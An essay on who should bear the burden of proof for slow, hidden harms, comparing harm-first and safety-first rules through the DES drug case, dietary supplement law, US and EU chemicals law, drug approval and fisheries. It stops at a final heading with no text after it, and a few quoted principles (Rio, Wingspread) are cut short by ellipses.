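# Burden of proof and the precautionary principle for slow, hidden harm

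## What a burden of proof is, and how slow hidden harm unsettles it

Whoever bears the burden of proof for a claim must supply evidence for it or lose the dispute. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before science has established a harm. Both are harder to apply when a harm is slow and hidden, meaning that it builds up undetected by existing observation and becomes plain only when it is large. In one well-documented case, American doctors prescribed the drug diethylstilbestrol (DES) to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage, and it caused cancers that surfaced in some of the women's daughters fifteen years or more after birth.

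### The DES case

Charles Dodds and his colleagues first made DES, a cheap synthetic oestrogen, in 1938, and a researcher reported that same year that it caused cancer in laboratory animals. *The DES story*, Ibarreta and Swan's chapter in a 2001 European Environment Agency book on early warnings, traces what followed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug for threatened miscarriage in 1947, when the evidence of benefit came from trials without control groups. A large placebo-controlled trial found no benefit in 1953, but doctors kept prescribing DES for almost two more decades. Nobody ran long-term toxicity tests, although Bernard Laplan, a physician who believed in the drug, had warned in 1948 of possible "latent effects on the reproductive and endocrine system" of the infant.

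Between 1966 and 1969, doctors treated eight women aged 15 to 22 for vaginal cancer, seven of them at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Nearly all had a type called clear-cell adenocarcinoma. The disease was rare even in older women, according to *History of Medicine* (2015), an article in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. "None of us had heard of it in young people," the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*.

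Herbst and two colleagues then ran a case-control study, which compares the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. According to Arizona State University's article on the study, *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, the researchers matched each patient with four women born at the same hospital within five days of her. They asked all the mothers about drugs, bleeding, smoking, X-rays and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES in that pregnancy, and none of the 32 control mothers had. If the drug had no connection with the cancer, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 100,000 such studies. The paper appeared on 22 April 1971.

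The FDA responded in November of that year with a bulletin to doctors, which the blog Journal of a DES Daughter reproduces. By then the agency knew of 27 cases. It stressed that studies of this type establish an association "and not necessarily a cause-and-effect relationship", and in the meantime it took what it called precautionary actions. It required manufacturers to list pregnancy as a contraindication on the label, required a warning on other oestrogens, and began further studies. These actions were not a ban, though many later accounts describe them as one.

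European authorities acted more slowly on DES than American ones. The Dutch health ministry advised against using it in pregnancy in 1974, France changed the label in 1977, and there are reports of use in Spain as late as 1983. This is the opposite of the conventional wisdom described by Wiener and Rogers (2002) in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, that Europe regulates uncertain risks early and the United States waits for evidence of harm.

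The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* estimates that 5 to 10 million Americans were exposed to the drug, counting both mothers and children. About 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer, roughly 40 times the usual risk. The more common injuries were much less conspicuous. By age 45, 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 15% of unexposed women, and 53% had delivered prematurely, compared with 18%. Infertility and premature birth have many causes, so no single case pointed to the drug.

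Ibarreta and Swan call the discovery a "fortuitous accident". Early enthusiasts for DES had worked in Boston, where use was heavy, so several patients came to the same hospital. Had they gone to different hospitals, doctors might never have connected the cancer to the drug, and without the cancer nobody would have had much reason to look for the reproductive damage. Herbst and his colleagues also checked the records of 675 patients treated with DES at another Boston hospital and found one case. If half of those pregnancies produced girls, the expected number at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would be about a third of a case. A follow-up of that size would usually have found no cases, and readers could easily have taken that as reassurance.

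### Burden, standard and default

People who argue about the burden of proof often confuse the burden, the standard of proof, and the default. The *burden* falls on whoever must provide evidence. The *standard of proof* is how strong that evidence must be to meet the burden. The *default* is what people assume or do until the burden is met.

Courts separate the question of who must prove a claim from the question of how much proof is needed. The accuser carries the burden in both civil and criminal cases, but a civil claimant usually needs only to show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A default about what to do can also differ from a default about what to believe. For example, a judge may hold a defendant in custody before trial while the law still presumes innocence.

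The FDA's bulletin changed only some of these settings. Before 1971, anyone who suspected DES had to show harm, and doctors prescribed it in the meantime. In November 1971 the agency lowered the standard by accepting a statistical association as enough for protective action, and it reversed the default by telling doctors to stop prescribing the drug. The burden of showing causation stayed where it was. The agency asked physicians to report cases and started its own studies, but it did not ask the manufacturers to show that the drug was safe.

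People can adopt a default without believing it is true. Toxicologists commonly set a limit for people by dividing the dose that appears acceptable in animals by 100. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats this as a precautionary default, an assumption that regulators use until better information replaces it. Regulators have to treat the substance in some way while research continues, and they can use this limit without concluding that people are a hundred times as sensitive as rats.

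### False alarms and missed harms

Anyone who draws a conclusion about harm can be wrong in two ways.

| | Harm is real | There is no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Conclusion: there is harm** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **Conclusion: there is no harm** | Missed harm | Correct reassurance |

Doctors who told patients in the 1950s that DES was safe for the baby made the error of missed harm. If the Boston cluster had been a coincidence, a warning against the drug would have been a false alarm. When a test starts by presuming no harm, statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and missed harm a type II error. The labels swap when the test starts by presuming harm, so the plain names are less confusing.

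With a fixed body of evidence, a stricter standard for declaring harm leads to fewer false alarms but more missed harms. Only better evidence reduces both. Researchers conventionally start by assuming no connection and guard mainly against false alarms, because a false finding in the literature misleads later work. But people keep taking a drug while researchers work out whether it is harmful, so several philosophers want regulators to prefer false alarms to missed harms.

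Critics of that preference object that systematically discounting evidence of safety distorts a person's picture of the world, and that over time the distortion may do more harm than it prevents. This objection has force against a rule about what to believe, but much less against a rule about what to do while the question is open. The toxicologists' factor of 100, for example, guides action without discounting any evidence.

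The table has no row for someone who draws no conclusion. A researcher can withhold a conclusion indefinitely, but a doctor seeing a patient has to either prescribe or not.

### Decline and stability are both claims

An old legal maxim places the burden of proof on the person who asserts, not the one who denies. This makes sense when one person makes a claim and another simply declines to accept it, but disputes about slow change are seldom like that.

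Suppose pupils average 100 points on a national reading test. One observer says the average is falling by half a point a year or more. A second says it is stable, meaning that it moves by less than half a point a year in either direction. A third has no view and so asserts nothing. The first two have each made a claim about the world that measurement could refute.

Suppose now that the best estimate is a fall of 0.3 points a year, with a margin of error of 0.6 either way. The true trend could be anything from a fall of 0.9 to a rise of 0.3. An observer who reports that the data do not show a decline is correct, but if she adds that reading is stable, she makes a further claim that the data do not support.

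The grammar of a claim does not settle who must prove it, because "there has been no decline" means the same as "pupils read at least as well as they used to", which is also an assertion. If the maxim applies, it applies to both observers, or to whichever spoke first. The result is what philosophers call burden tennis, in which each side keeps returning the burden of proof to the other.

A common refinement puts the burden on whoever challenges the status quo. With DES, this rule would have moved the burden from the drug's promoters to its doubters within a few years, although nobody had learned anything new about its long-term safety. In 1947 the status quo was pregnancy without the drug, so its promoters were the challengers. A few years later, prescribing it was normal practice, so the doubters were the challengers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether a burden counts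 as "reversed" depends on the status quo, and suggests asking instead who has to prove what, and with what kind of evidence.

There may still be good reasons to start by assuming stability. Perhaps most suspected declines turn out not to be real, or false alarms do more damage than missed harms. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Three forms of the precautionary principle

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from 1992. Under it, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government may not decline to act merely because the science is incomplete, though it may still decline because the measure costs too much or the damage would be minor. Principle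 15 does not specify who has to produce evidence.

A more demanding form of the principle calls for action. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, gives their full statement in its account, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if cause and effect are not fully established scientifically. The drafters dropped Rio's conditions that the damage be serious and the measures cost-effective.

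The next sentence of the Wingspread statement reverses the burden of proof. The proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of ...", and so must first show that the activity is safe. The participants complained that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the hard task of proving what had injured them.

MacLeod, in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle* (2004), compares nine formulations and argues that these forms should not be placed on one scale from mild to severe, with the reversed burden at the severe end. Restricting an activity and shifting the burden of proof are different kinds of step, and each can be mild or severe. A rule that asks for modest proof of safety in a few cases is milder than a 1982 UN resolution under which an activity "shall not proceed" if people do not fully understand its potential adverse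 effects.

The effect of reversing the burden therefore depends heavily on the standard of proof, which the Wingspread statement doesn't specify. Critics took it to demand certainty that an activity is safe, which no one could provide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that a misconception, because the idea is to prove safety only up to some threshold. The critics' reading is understandable, though, because SEHN's own summary has an activity's proponents vouching for its "harmlessness", and one of the formulations MacLeod collects requires them to show that no harm will follow.

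For DES, the standard of evidence would have mattered more than who bore the burden of proof. Had the FDA in 1947 demanded evidence that exposed babies were healthy at birth, manufacturers could probably have supplied it, because the drug had no obvious acute effects. A demand for long-term animal studies would have been harder to meet. A requirement to prove benefit, which drug approval law now imposes, might have been enough to keep it off the market without any safety rule, since the drug did not work. That also makes DES an easy case for precaution, because unlike most disputed activities, it had no known benefit in pregnancy after 1953 to weigh against even a small risk.

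### What makes a harm slow and hidden

The clearest feature of the DES case is latency, the time between exposure to a cause and observable harm from it. Ibarreta and Swan plot sales of the drug alongside diagnoses of the cancer, and the two curves match when they shift one curve by twenty years. Until the late 1960s, people would have seen no cancers among the daughters whether or not the drug was dangerous.

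In other respects DES was easier to detect than many slow harms. The investigators had an unexposed group, because most mothers had not taken the drug. One manufacturer advertised its version as "recommended for routine prophylaxis in all pregnancies". If every doctor had followed that advice, all 32 control mothers would have taken DES too, and the comparison would have shown no difference. The investigators also had a baseline. Massachusetts General had no record of this cancer in a woman under 50 before 1966, so a handful of cases stood out. New figures cannot stand out where nobody recorded the earlier level, or where people have come to regard a degraded level as normal (the problem of shifting baselines). Records of exposure disappear too. According to the National Cancer Institute, it is now impossible in most cases to confirm whether a particular woman took the drug.

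Small yearly change and noisy measurement cause trouble in combination. Return to the reading test, and suppose that the average really is falling by half a point a year while random influences push each year's result up or down by about three points (its standard deviation). The standard error of the estimated trend, which measures its uncertainty after *n* yearly tests, is

3 × √(12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1))).

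Researchers usually accept a trend as real once it is about twice its standard error. Here that takes twelve yearly tests, by which time the average has dropped by five and a half points. Even then, the chance of detecting the fall is about 50%, because random error is as likely to make the estimated trend too shallow as too steep.

The observer who says that reading is stable has the same statistical problem. Even if the average is not changing at all, twelve years of results would barely be enough to rule out a fall of half a point a year. Whichever side carries the burden of proof will probably fail to meet it for a decade, even if that side is right, and until then people will follow the default. With DES the default was to prescribe, and it remained so in the United States for the 24 years between the FDA's approval and its warning.

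## The view that harm must be shown before anything is restricted

People who hold this view put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. Until that person shows harm, or a serious enough risk of it, the activity continues by default. The view's best-known recent defenders write about technology and developed it largely in reply to the precautionary principle.

### The rule and its defenders

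Max More wrote *The Proactionary Principle* as a direct rival to the precautionary principle after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to extend human abilities. More argues that, because the freedom to innovate is valuable, the burden of proof "belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". In his view, decision makers should consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable. They should deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and count the opportunities that a restriction destroys against it. If an activity also brings benefits, they should give its harms less weight the more feasible it is to adapt to them.

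Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, defends a similar default, "innovation allowed", that applies unless there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and he accepts early restrictions where a threat is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. But he argues that precaution generally makes no sense for several kinds of alleged harm, including harm with a distant or unclear timeline, which describes nearly all slow, hidden harm.

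### Why suspicion is not enough

People can imagine endless hidden harms from any new product. A new sweetener might damage the kidneys after thirty years, or lower the fertility of its users' grandchildren, and nobody could rule out either today. But keeping the sweetener off the market could also cause any number of harms, since people would go on eating sugar. If the mere possibility of harm were enough to justify a ban, the same standard would also rule out the ban itself.

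Thierer takes a version of this argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who in 1988 criticised the demand for "trial without error". He argued that if people must know how an action will turn out before they take it, they cannot do anything, including things that would reduce the hazards they already live with.

Testing does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a regulator tests a harmless product for 20 unrelated harms, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 tests, it is over 99%. The regulator could require stronger evidence before counting a result as a sign of harm, but would then miss more real harms.

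This is a good argument against acting on bare suspicion, but a much weaker one against acting on suspicion backed by some evidence. The doubts about DES had such evidence from the start. The drug caused cancer in animals, and Laplan named the organ systems at risk in 1948. A rule can require specific evidence of that kind without requiring proof of actual harm.

Defenders of the view also appeal to scientific practice. Researchers usually accept an effect only if chance alone would produce such a result no more than 5% of the time. This convention guards against false findings, which lead later researchers to look for mechanisms that don't exist. If one team misses a real effect, another can still find it. On this argument, a government that bans something on weaker evidence than a journal would accept is making the mistake the convention is meant to prevent.

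*Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (M'Gonigle, Jamieson and colleagues, 1994) replies that the convention controls only false alarms. How often a study misses a real harm depends on its statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Most environmental studies that found no effect did not evaluate their power, and regulators licensed some pesticides on limited results that later proved wrong. Courts also paid little attention to power. The paper cites a computer search of several decades of American judgments that found three mentions of the concept. The scientific defence therefore depends on a second team looking for the harm, and on nobody treating the first team's result as reassurance in the meantime.

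### Liberty and adaptation

The argument from liberty, which does not depend on error rates, is that people may ordinarily act without asking permission, and an official who stops them owes them a reason they can examine and dispute. Otherwise, anyone with a sufficiently frightening story could veto what others do. In a 2020 book excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Thierer writes that innovators should generally count as "innocent until proven guilty". He adds that families and firms can be as cautious as they like, but that not every wise habit would make a good law.

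The comparison with criminal trials is weaker than it looks. The law presumes innocence largely because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong, and withdrawing a product punishes nobody in that sense. The people exposed to a product also have liberties. Women who took DES agreed to the treatment without knowing what it could do, and their daughters never agreed to it. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, observe that people tend to want more or less knowledge before acting depending on whether they stand to gain or to be harmed. Liberty is a strong reason to leave people alone when they knowingly take a risk themselves, but a weaker one when they impose the risk on others.

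The argument from adaptation is that people usually resist a new technology, then gradually adapt to it and accept it, a cycle Thierer describes. In 1890 two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, called for limits on public photography, but people got used to cameras and developed manners for using them. Privacy advocates objected in 2004 when Google's new email service, Gmail, matched advertisements to the words in users' messages, but by 2012 it had 425 million users.

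Early regulation can also delay this learning. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the example of rules that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of early motor cars. Regulators were treating the car like a runaway horse. The rules kept cars to walking pace, so pedestrians had no need to learn how to behave around faster traffic.

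But in all these cases people could see what they were adapting to. Gmail's users saw the advertisements, and pedestrians saw the cars. Nobody could adapt to the cancers caused by DES in the years before they appeared. For slow, hidden harm, the argument that people adapt is the weakest of the four, because it assumes that they will notice the harm in time to respond.

### Can anyone prove a negative?

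Defenders of this view often object that a reversed burden is impossible to meet, because nobody can prove that something is harmless. Lawyers call a demand for impossible proof a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. For example, the owner of a patented manufacturing process may suspect that a rival is using it but cannot see inside the rival's factory. A court can presume that the rival used the process unless the rival shows otherwise, or give the patent owner access to the rival's records.

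Both remedies help whichever side lacks access to the evidence, which in disputes about products is often the public. So the idea of a devil's proof does not automatically favour the innovator. A patient in 1950 who had to prove that DES would harm her unborn daughter would also have faced a devil's proof.

The usual answer to the objection is that safety need only be shown to a stated standard. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a revision of More's text, attacks a rule that would forbid any new technology without scientific proof that "no harm" will result. Nobody could satisfy that rule, but regulators ask for less in practice. *Dietary Supplements* (Porter 2007), a report for the US Congress, explains that drug makers must prove safety and effectiveness through "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which a drug can pass or fail.

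The standard for proving a negative of this kind can even be numerical. Suppose a manufacturer must show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters develop a particular cancer. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no cases among *n* daughters would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. A manufacturer who followed 3,000 daughters and found no cases would therefore meet the standard. With DES, however, the study would have had to run until the daughters were in their twenties, and it would have given no evidence about infertility.

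Lyons (2026) makes a better version of the objection in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for AEI against drug-style approval of AI models. He argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties and measurable risks, while a language model can behave differently across a nearly infinite range of inputs. Nobody can certify that a model is safe if they can't list what might go wrong. But this argument overstates the difference between models and drugs. DES had a fixed chemistry, yet nobody tested how it would affect the patients' daughters as teenagers. Drug regulators test for the harms they can name and then, as AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) notes, require surveillance after approval because they cannot anticipate every consequence.

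### Dietary supplements under the 1994 Act

American law on dietary supplements comes close to applying this view. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, manufacturers do not have to show that a supplement is safe or effective before selling it. In most cases they don't have to tell the FDA that it exists, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Dietary supplements* (2017). The safety provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, covers products that present "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury". The government "shall bear the burden of proof on each element" in any proceeding under this provision, and the court decides the issue afresh.

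The Act requires a manufacturer to notify the FDA at least 75 days before selling an ingredient that was not on the US market before 15 October 1994, and to include a history of use or other evidence of safety. The government can act if there is too little information to give "reasonable assurance" that the ingredient poses no significant or unreasonable risk. Older ingredients are exempt from this requirement, whether or not anyone has studied them.

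The first serious test was ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight or improve athletic performance. In Porter's account, the FDA proposed limits on dose and duration in 1997, after several hundred reports of ill effects, including deaths. Congress's audit office found in 1999 that the reports justified concern but did not support the particular limits, and the agency withdrew them in April 2000. By then it had received about 1,200 reports. It reopened the matter in 2003, after several athletes died, and banned ephedra supplements in February 2004. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *FDA to Ban Ephedra* (2003) notes that this was the first ban under the Act. A district court overturned the ban in 2005, but an appeals court upheld it in 2006.

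Much of the dispute was about the standard of proof. Porter writes that the agency had to demonstrate that a supplement "causes harm". In FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004), the agency argued that it needed only evidence of risk, not proof that the product had injured particular people. The agency considered a risk unreasonable if it outweighed the product's benefits, and it found little benefit from ephedra beyond modest short-term weight loss. This reading left the burden of proof on the government but made it much lighter.

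The harm from ephedra was also comparatively easy to detect. For the strongest cases of heart attack and stroke, outside reviewers required evidence that the person had taken the product within the previous 24 hours. Even so, the ban came almost seven years after it was first proposed. If a supplement caused heart disease after twenty years, reviewers could not use such close timing to link the two. Porter points out that without testing before sale there was no reliable baseline for comparison, that the FDA depended on voluntary reports, and that supplement users were less likely than other consumers to make them.

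The argument over this law continues. In July 2026 the American College of Physicians proposed requiring approval before supplements are sold, but the main trade associations rejected the idea (Stern, 2026, *‘Not prescription drugs’*). In October the FDA issued final guidance on new ingredients that suggests 25 years as a benchmark for a history of safe use (Daniells, 2026, *NDI notifications*). The first DES cancers took less time than that to appear, but 25 years of use are informative only if someone has recorded what happened to the users. After the November elections, trade groups were preparing for Congress to reconsider mandatory product listing (Stern, 2026, *Supplement groups seek bipartisan progress after midterms*), which would at least let the FDA know what is on sale.

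### Industrial chemicals under the 1976 Act and its reform

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave companies little reason to look for problems with their chemicals. It left about 62,000 chemicals on the market without requiring anyone to review them. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome measure that would deal with it. To order a company to run tests, it generally had to find that the chemical might pose such a risk or that production and exposure were substantial. A company with a new chemical had to give the agency 90 days' notice but did not have to supply a basic set of safety data, and it could go ahead if the agency did not object.

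The EPA tried in 1989 to phase out most products containing asbestos, which scientists already knew caused cancer. A federal appeals court struck down most of the rule in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, largely because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail. The agency could not meet the burden of proof even though the harm was no longer hidden. After that ruling, it completed no further ban of an existing chemical under the same provision of the Toxic Substances Control Act before Congress amended the law in 2016.

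The reform removed the "least burdensome" requirement, told the EPA to judge risk without considering cost, and made it easier for the agency to order tests. For existing chemicals, the agency must still show unreasonable risk. For new ones, Congress reversed the default. A company must wait until the EPA has made a finding about safety, and the agency must impose restrictions if it has too little information to judge. In 2024, the EPA banned chrysotile asbestos, the only form that companies still imported, 35 years after its first attempt.

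### What defenders can say about harm no one can yet see

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, also published by AEI, argues that no regulator can prevent a harm that nobody can foresee. For example, a regulator in the 1890s who put the burden of proof on car makers would have asked about collisions and frightened horses, but would have had no reason to ask about carbon emissions. Reversing the burden therefore gives little protection against dangers that nobody has imagined. This argument does not cover dangers that someone has described but nobody has investigated, such as the one Laplan raised.

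Howell prefers to plan for redress and insurance. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, similarly trusts judges to apply long-standing general law to new technologies. The DES litigation partly supports him. Many daughters could not identify which company had made the DES pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. But the daughters could sue only because researchers had already found the cause, and damages did not restore anyone's fertility.

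Defenders can also support monitoring for harm, since monitoring restricts people far less than a ban does. More's 2005 revision adds a trigger for revisiting decisions when conditions may have changed, and a government could apply it to a decision to permit something. In 1948, health authorities could have let doctors keep prescribing DES while researchers followed 3,000 of the exposed daughters. By 1970 the researchers would probably have seen two or three cases of a cancer that almost never occurs in young women. They would have found the danger without relying on the chance discovery of a cluster of cases in Boston, but hardly any sooner, and doctors would have prescribed the drug throughout.

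## The view that safety must be shown before anything is deployed

A twenty-year study of the DES daughters would have cost money, and the companies selling the drug had no reason to pay for it. Defenders of a reversed burden of proof want to give companies a reason to fund such studies. Under their rule, whoever proposes an activity that might do serious harm must first show, to a stated standard, that it is safe enough. Until then, the activity is banned or restricted by default.

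### Hans Jonas and the worse forecast

The philosophical case for this rule owes much to Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born American philosopher whose book *The Imperative of Responsibility* appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. According to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014), scholars generally accept that the book laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, although Jonas never used that name.

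Jonas argued that modern technology had outgrown traditional ethics because its effects now reach the whole planet and the distant future, further than anyone can predict. He had already treated the search for adequate knowledge of those effects as a moral duty in an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972). In the meantime, he thought people should act only in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

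Hans Jonas called his practical advice for dealing with conflicting forecasts the "heuristics of fear". He advised people "to give ear to those that warn catastrophe" (Bertrand, 2019, *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*). Jonas meant fear to be a way of learning, because people often recognise what matters to them only when they see that they could lose it (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*).

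Jonas gave two reasons for favouring the worse forecast that apply directly to slow harm. Large technological changes leave less room to correct mistakes than gradual ones do. And once a technology has taken hold, it gathers momentum and becomes harder to refuse. By the time a slow harm becomes plain, people's jobs and habits may depend on its cause.

Jonas went further than most supporters of precaution. Bertrand notes that the precautionary principle treats protective measures as provisional, to be adjusted as the science improves. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away, and that the possibility of the worst outcomes was reason enough to act, whatever their probability. His position is defensible for threats to the survival of humanity, which were his main concern, but it would be unworkable for everyday products such as a new sweetener.

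Jonas also argued that it is unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). This is fair if people changed course because of the warning, but if they ignored it and nothing happened, it was a false alarm.

### Sachs's narrower rule

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), the American law professor Noah Sachs defends a version of the principle that a legislature could enact. Under this version, when an activity or product poses a serious threat to health or the environment, the government should presume that regulation applies, even if scientists do not fully understand the threat. The proponent of the activity then has the burden of overcoming that presumption.

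Unlike the Wingspread statement, this definition covers only serious threats, and Sachs would not apply it where there is no credible evidence of a risk. He leaves the standard of proof to legislation, which could require the proponent to show that there is no substantial risk, that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that the activity will follow specified safety measures. The default could be a ban, a warning label, or a limit on where and how people use the product.

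Sachs also divides the burden of proof into two duties, as lawyers usually do. The *burden of production* is the duty to do the research and hand over the evidence. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision maker that the evidence meets the standard. A law can impose one on a company without the other.

Sachs argues partly on moral grounds that people who profit from exposing the public to a risk owe the public a justification. He also has a practical argument. He accepts that lawsuits and informed consent can deal with risks to a few identifiable people, but they work badly when a harm is thinly spread, has complicated causes or takes decades to appear, because the victims may never find out what injured them. This is a good reply to those who would leave slow harm to the courts.

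He adds that American law already applies the rule widely. Pesticide makers, hazardous waste site operators, airport builders and doctors all need permission first. These examples show that officials can run such a system, but they are weaker evidence that it can deal with slow, hidden harm, because a medical licensing board tests for skills it already knows how to examine.

### What a seller gains by not looking

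The main argument for the reversed burden is about incentives. Suppose a company will earn $100 million from a product. A long-term safety study would cost $5 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a harm serious enough to end all sales. If the company runs the study before selling anything, it can expect to earn 0.9 × $100 million − $5 million, or $85 million.

| Company's expected earnings | No study | Study first |
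|---|---|---|
| **It may sell until someone shows harm** | $100 million | $85 million |
| **It must show safety before selling** | $0 | $85 million |

The study is worth the same to the company under both rules, but what the company earns by skipping it depends on the rule. A company that is free to sell loses $15 million on average by looking for harm, while one that must show safety first earns nothing unless it looks.

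The top row leaves out the chance that the harm comes to light anyway and the victims sue. When the harm is slow and hidden, a lawsuit is unlikely and would come late. Sachs cites the legal scholar David Dana, who argues that profit-seeking companies will not pay for tests when a risk is theoretical, its effects would appear in the distant future, and people could easily miss their cause. The threat of lawsuits can even discourage research, because plaintiffs can use a study that finds a hazard as evidence. Another legal scholar, Wendy Wagner, calls the result "strategic ignorance".

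American chemicals law before the 2016 reform fits this prediction. By 2011, basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that companies had put on the market, according to Sachs. The Environmental Protection Agency could order tests, but each order took two to ten years.

A weakness of the reversed burden is that it rewards a company for producing evidence that satisfies the regulator, which is not always the evidence that would reveal harm. In the case of the cancer that strikes 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters, if the regulator accepts any study that finds no cases, a company that follows 300 daughters instead of 3,000 raises its chance of passing from 5% to 74%. The regulator can prevent this by rejecting studies too small to detect the harm.

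The rule can also keep harmless products off the market. If a safety study costs $5 million and the product would earn only $4 million, nobody will pay for the study.

### New drugs: the laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed more than a hundred people. The following year, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. They did not have to show that it worked. An application took effect automatically if the FDA raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days.

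Congress amended the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Since then, a company has had to wait for the FDA to explicitly approve a drug before selling it, however long that takes. The company must also provide substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug has the effect it claims.

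Before testing a new drug on people, a company must send the FDA the results of animal and laboratory studies and a plan for the trials. To sell the drug, it must submit full reports of its studies of safety and effectiveness, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA then judges whether the drug is safe and effective for the uses on that label. Sachs calls this a particularly potent form of the reversed burden of proof, because the default is a complete ban backed by criminal penalties.

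DES is an awkward case for defenders of the rule, because the FDA approved it for use in pregnancy in 1947, when the 1938 law already required manufacturers to show that their drugs were safe. The manufacturers met that requirement without any long-term study of the children. Requiring proof of safety protects people only from harms that the tests can detect, and most drug trials are still much shorter than the time the DES cancers took to appear.

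### Chemicals: "no data, no market"

The European Union adopted its main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), in 2006. Under its "no data, no market" rule, a company may not make or import one tonne or more of a chemical a year without registering it. The requirements grow with the volume, and at ten tonnes a company must submit what Sachs describes as a basic set of toxicity data.

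The law applies to old chemicals as well as new ones, with a final deadline of 2018 for existing substances. In the thirty years before it passed, European regulators had required only seventy risk assessments, although companies were producing more than 30,000 chemicals in quantities above one ton. Companies had a strong reason to comply, because the European chemicals market was worth €537 billion.

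But once a company has registered a chemical by supplying the data and its own assessment of the risks, it may sell the chemical without any authority having concluded that it is safe. For most chemicals, REACH therefore shifts the burden of production to companies but leaves the burden of persuasion with the authorities, who still have to show an unacceptable risk if they want to restrict a chemical.

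The law is stricter for certain substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. Once the EU places one of these on its authorisation list, a company that wants to keep using it must apply for permission and show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

Sachs acknowledges that even extensive testing may not reveal what very low doses of a chemical do to people. He therefore wants the chemical restricted by default while that question remains open. Registration under REACH does not impose such a restriction.

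### Fisheries: Dayton's proposal

Paul Dayton, a marine ecologist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, proposed reversing the burden of proof for fishing in a 1998 article in *Science*. Fishery managers usually had to show that fishing was doing damage before they could limit it. Fish populations naturally vary greatly from year to year, so the proof often came too late. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that by 1994 catches had levelled off or begun to fall in about 60% of the world's 200 leading fisheries.

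Dayton argued that people who want to exploit the sea should have to show that they will cause no ecologically significant long-term change, much as drug companies must show that their products are safe. He reasoned that a false alarm costs fishers income until managers lift the restriction, but an ecosystem may take decades to recover from a harm that was missed, if it recovers at all.

The comparison with drugs fails in one important way, because a drug has a single sponsor while a fishery may have thousands of boats. Each owner could truthfully show that his own catch makes no measurable difference, even as the fleet depletes the stock. The burden of proof would have to fall on the whole fleet, which would need an unfished area for comparison. Where no such area remains, nobody can easily establish what an undamaged ecosystem would look like.

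Reversing the burden of proof is much easier before an industry exists. In 2018, nine countries and the European Union agreed to keep commercial fishing out of the central Arctic Ocean for an initial 16 years while scientists study it. Nobody was fishing there commercially, so nobody lost a livelihood.

### Patients and whole societies

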